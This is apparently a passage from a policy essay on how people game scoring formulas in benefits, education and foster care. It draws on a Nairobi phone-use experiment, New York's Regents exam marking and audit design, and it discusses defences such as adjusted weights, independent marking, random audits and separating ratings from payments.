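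The researchers first measured how people used their phones when nothing depended on it. Then they paid randomly chosen participants to change one habit at a time, for instance 12 shillings for every incoming call in a week, to see how easily each habit changed. They estimated that sending texts was about 17 times easier to change than making calls. Incoming messages were harder to change than outgoing ones, since they depend on someone else. People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found gaming 2.5 times easier than those at the 10th.

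The researchers used these estimates to build two kinds of formula, each based on three habits. The standard kind weighted the habits by how well they had predicted the answer before anyone had a reason to change them. The adjusted kind also allowed for how people would respond. In the formula for income, the adjustment cut the weight on outgoing texts by almost three-quarters but the weight on outgoing calls by only 13%.

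In the final weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, a high earner. Some saw the exact weights and had a calculator for their payment, while others were told only what the app was meant to predict. The table gives the typical error in the payments, averaged over formulas for income, intelligence and phone activity.

| | Standard formula | Adjusted formula |
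|---|---|---|
| Weights hidden | $4.00 | $3.80 |
| Weights shown | $4.93 | $4.31 |

When the weights were public, the adjusted formula was about 13% more accurate than the standard one. A later analysis, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), estimates the loss from disclosure at 23% for the standard formula and 9.3% for the adjusted one. This is a 59% reduction, but the margin of error runs from about a fifth of the loss to nearly all of it.

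The experiment is good evidence that a scorer can anticipate gaming and limit the damage, but it provides little evidence about whether the scores were accurate to begin with. The three habits in the income formula explained about 2% of the differences in people's incomes, so the formula predicted income poorly even when nobody was gaming it. The payments averaged around $3 a week, and the study ended before people had years to learn better ways to game the scores.

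Agencies often respond to gaming by revising the formula afterward, as Colombia did with each version of SISBEN. The researchers simulated this approach and found that it can fail badly. When a formula relied on a habit that was easy to change, people changed it. The next formula moved its weight elsewhere, people adapted again, and the one after that went back to the original habit. In one simulation, the formulas were still swinging back and forth after a thousand rounds. The adjusted formula avoided this cycle by assuming from the start that people would respond.

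A social service would find it harder to measure how difficult each item is to manipulate, since it can hardly pay caseworkers to falsify children's records as an experiment. It could instead ask people who know the work. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including academics and staff at the Nairobi research centre, to guess how Kenyans would respond. Their guesses correlated quite well (0.75) with the measured difficulty of manipulation, although they underestimated it. Experienced assessors could probably rank the items on a child welfare form by how hard they are to manipulate.

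Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, give a method for choosing weights that resist manipulation when the scorer knows how much effort manipulation takes. *Linear Models are Robust Optimal Under Strategic Behavior* covers the harder case in which the scorer knows only some of the ways to manipulate the score. It judges each rule by its worst possible result and favours simple weighted sums, which gives some support to agencies that already use them.

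### Hiding the weights or drawing them by lot

Another way to protect a score is to hide which answers count. Jeremy Bentham recommended this for civil service examinations in 1830, reasoning that candidates who couldn't predict the questions would have to study everything. Bevan and Hood made a similar argument about English hospitals in 2004.

In *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) model a worker who has two tasks and knows which is easier, and an employer who doesn't know and wants both done. If the employer publishes how much each task counts, the worker concentrates too much on the easier one. The employer can instead announce that a coin toss, made after the work is done, will decide which task counts for more.

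Suppose a hospital can earn 100 points on emergency care alone, 100 on cancer care alone, or 50 on each. After the year ends, a coin toss decides which service has a weight of 80% and which has 20%. A hospital that concentrated on emergency care scores 80 or 20, and one that divided its effort scores 50 either way. Both average 50, but a chief executive who would lose their job for scoring 20 will divide the effort.

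Random weights discourage manipulation only if the people being scored dislike risk. A manager who cares only about the average result will still do whatever is easier. Ball likewise finds that random weights only add error to scores if the people scored are indifferent to risk. Ederer and colleagues also prove that open weights are better if the worker has no private knowledge of which task is easier, or if the employer doesn't much mind lopsided work. In their model, random weights do better when workers strongly dislike risk, when luck has little effect on the measures, or when the worker only slightly prefers one task to the other.

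In the model, the employer pays higher wages to compensate workers for that risk. A hospital trust might reasonably accept some uncertainty, but no one compensates a foster family whose payment depends on a random draw, and poor families are the least able to cope with a bad draw. Random weights therefore suit ratings of large organisations much better than decisions about clients.

Keeping fixed weights secret is simpler, and it had some effect in Nairobi. People who knew only that the app was looking for high earners tended to make fewer calls and send more texts, the reverse of what high earners do. But secret weights can become known, as they did in Colombia when the planning department explained the formula to officials. Some groups may also learn more than others. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (2021) models people who work out a hidden formula from the scores of others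 in their own group, so different groups can end up with different ideas of what counts. A housing applicant in a large shelter may hear from dozens of people which answers led to a flat, while someone sleeping alone in a car hears from no one. Ball warns that hiding a formula can reduce accuracy because people with different beliefs about it distort their answers by different amounts.

Secrecy also weakens appeals. A family that knows the formula can see that it was refused the benefit because the interviewer made a mistake about a flush toilet. Without the formula, it can only complain that the result feels wrong, and an official can't easily show that the result is right. European Union data protection law requires "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions, which limits how much an agency can hide. People who can't check a score may reasonably suspect favouritism,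 especially in a service that once ran on favours.

The Nairobi results suggest that publishing a scoring formula reduces its accuracy less than agencies might fear. If an adjusted formula loses about 9% of its accuracy when everyone can see it, a benefits office that keeps its formula secret would give up a lot of accountability to avoid a fairly modest loss. The figure comes from one experiment with small payments, so a programme with larger stakes should expect a larger loss.

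### What independent marking did in New York

Weights matter less if someone with no stake in the result checks the answers. The clearest measurement comes from New York's Regents exams, which pupils must pass to finish high school. Each exam combines points from multiple-choice questions, short answers and essays into a score from 0 to 100. For the standard diploma, a pupil needed at least 65 in five core subjects, and for years teachers at the pupil's own school marked the exams.

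Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, found the same kind of pile-up in New York City scores as in Colombia. Andrews (2016) reports that pupils were five times as likely to get 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history. Between 2004 and 2010, teachers raised more than 40% of the core-subject scores that would otherwise have fallen just short of a cut-off, or about 6% of all the tests.

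The state already required other teachers at the school to re-mark maths and science papers that scored between 60 and 64. This was supposed to make scores more accurate, but it covered only pupils who had just failed. A second marker could raise a 64 to a 65, while a 66 that was too high would stand. The second marker also worked at the same school as the first and might know the pupil.

In 2011 the state told schools to stop re-marking those papers, and manipulation fell by about 80%. In 2012 teachers from other schools began marking the papers at a few central sites, and the pile-up disappeared. The single score, the cut-off and the stakes for pupils remained. This is the best evidence that a service can keep a high-stakes total and stop people manipulating it.

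Both changes applied to all schools at once, so none remained under the old rules for comparison, although the timing makes any other cause unlikely. Counting scores around a cut-off also can't reveal markers who are generous to everyone. Exam papers can be sent to another building for marking, but to check a rating of a child's sleep, a foster care agency would have to send a second assessor to the home, or at least ask one to rate the case from school reports and doctors' notes.

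Dee and colleagues conclude that teachers mostly raised scores out of kindness. Pay and school ratings didn't explain the pattern, and manipulation occurred in every school. Like the Wisconsin caseworkers, the teachers were protecting people from a rule with a strict cutoff. A pupil whose score a teacher raised was about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate, but about 10 points less likely to complete the requirements for a more advanced diploma, probably because some pupils moved on without learning the basics.

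Ending the practice therefore hurt some pupils. In a 2016 version of the study, Dee and colleagues estimated that the graduation gap between Black and white pupils would be about 5% larger without the inflated scores. They also cite research from Romania, where cameras in exam rooms reduced cheating but left fewer poor pupils able to go to college. A service that brings in independent assessors takes away unofficial help, and it should decide beforehand whether to replace that help with official support.

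### How much checking is enough

An agency can deter cheating by reassessing only some families. In the invented case, getting the family over the line was worth 4.5 units to the assessor and adding the four false points took 4, which leaves a gain of 0.5. If a second assessor visits one family in ten, chosen at random, and the first assessor loses 10 units for a proven falsification, the expected penalty is 1, which is more than the gain. This works only if the penalty is real, and Colombia's planners complained that theirs was undefined.

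Manipulation is hard to prove in ratings that rely on judgement, such as anger control. Suppose the difference between two honest assessors' totals for the same child has a standard deviation of two points. A three-point gap on one child then proves almost nothing. Over 20 children, the average difference should stay within about one point if both assessors are honest, so an average of three would be hard to explain as honest disagreement. Audits of these ratings should therefore judge an assessor's whole caseload. Training everyone to score alike, as California is paying to do, would help by reducing honest disagreement and making manipulation easier to detect.

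Checks must also be hard to predict. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study of a ban on selling an endangered fish in Chile. When enforcement became stricter, vendors learned how the inspections worked and so how to get round them. If an agency always audits scores just above the cut-off, assessors will learn to aim a few points higher.

Outside records, such as a school's attendance register or a pharmacy's record of collected prescriptions, are cheaper than second visits. They are also better evidence than asking the same household again, as long as the school or pharmacy has nothing to gain from what they show, such as higher payments. In Indonesia, adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey, presumably because they thought that survey might count as well.

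### Cutting the tie between care and money

The other defences assume that people will want to manipulate the score. The simplest defence is to remove their reason by attaching no money to it. In Ball's model, the points a person adds rise in proportion to what is at stake, so doubling the money doubles the manipulation, and Ball proves that decisions become less accurate as the stake grows. With no money at stake, the assessor can record what they see. The permanency consultant in Wisconsin wanted CANS kept separate from money in this way.

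The state must still decide what to pay, and it could pay the same supplement for every foster child. Suppose that 80 of 100 foster children cost their families an extra $100 a month and the other 20 cost an extra $600. The average is $200, but a flat supplement of that amount overpays by $100 for each of the 80 children and falls short by $400 for each of the other 20. No one has a reason to exaggerate a child's needs, but foster parents have a strong reason to turn down the most troubled children, who already wait longest for a home.

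A higher flat rate reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The state could also reimburse costs that can be verified outside the negotiation, such as travel to therapy, damage to the home or unpaid leave from work. Reimbursement would have suited the child whose depression returned every winter, because the foster parent really did leave work. But it would do little to compensate for sleepless nights, which produce no receipt, and it would bring back the paperwork that led caseworkers to change ratings.

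For needs that neither method covers, a separate assessor could carry out a short payment assessment with few questions, most of them checkable. Fixing the result for a full year would let a family help a child improve without losing income within months. People would also try to manipulate this second assessment, because it would determine payments. But it could have independent assessors and random audits from the start, and an inflated answer would not send a child to therapy they don't need.

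The agency has to keep care ratings separate from payment decisions in practice. If a payment officer looks up the care ratings to settle a doubtful claim, caseworkers will soon learn to keep the ratings consistent with the claims, and the ratings will again rise with payments. The agency can safely compare ratings and payments only in bulk, for instance by checking whether payments in one county are much higher than recorded needs would suggest.

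Staff may also neglect a care assessment when no money depends on it, as seems to have happened with Wisconsin's good, fair or poor rating of placements. They have a reason to fill in an assessment properly if they use it themselves, to choose a home for a child or to see whether a treatment is working.
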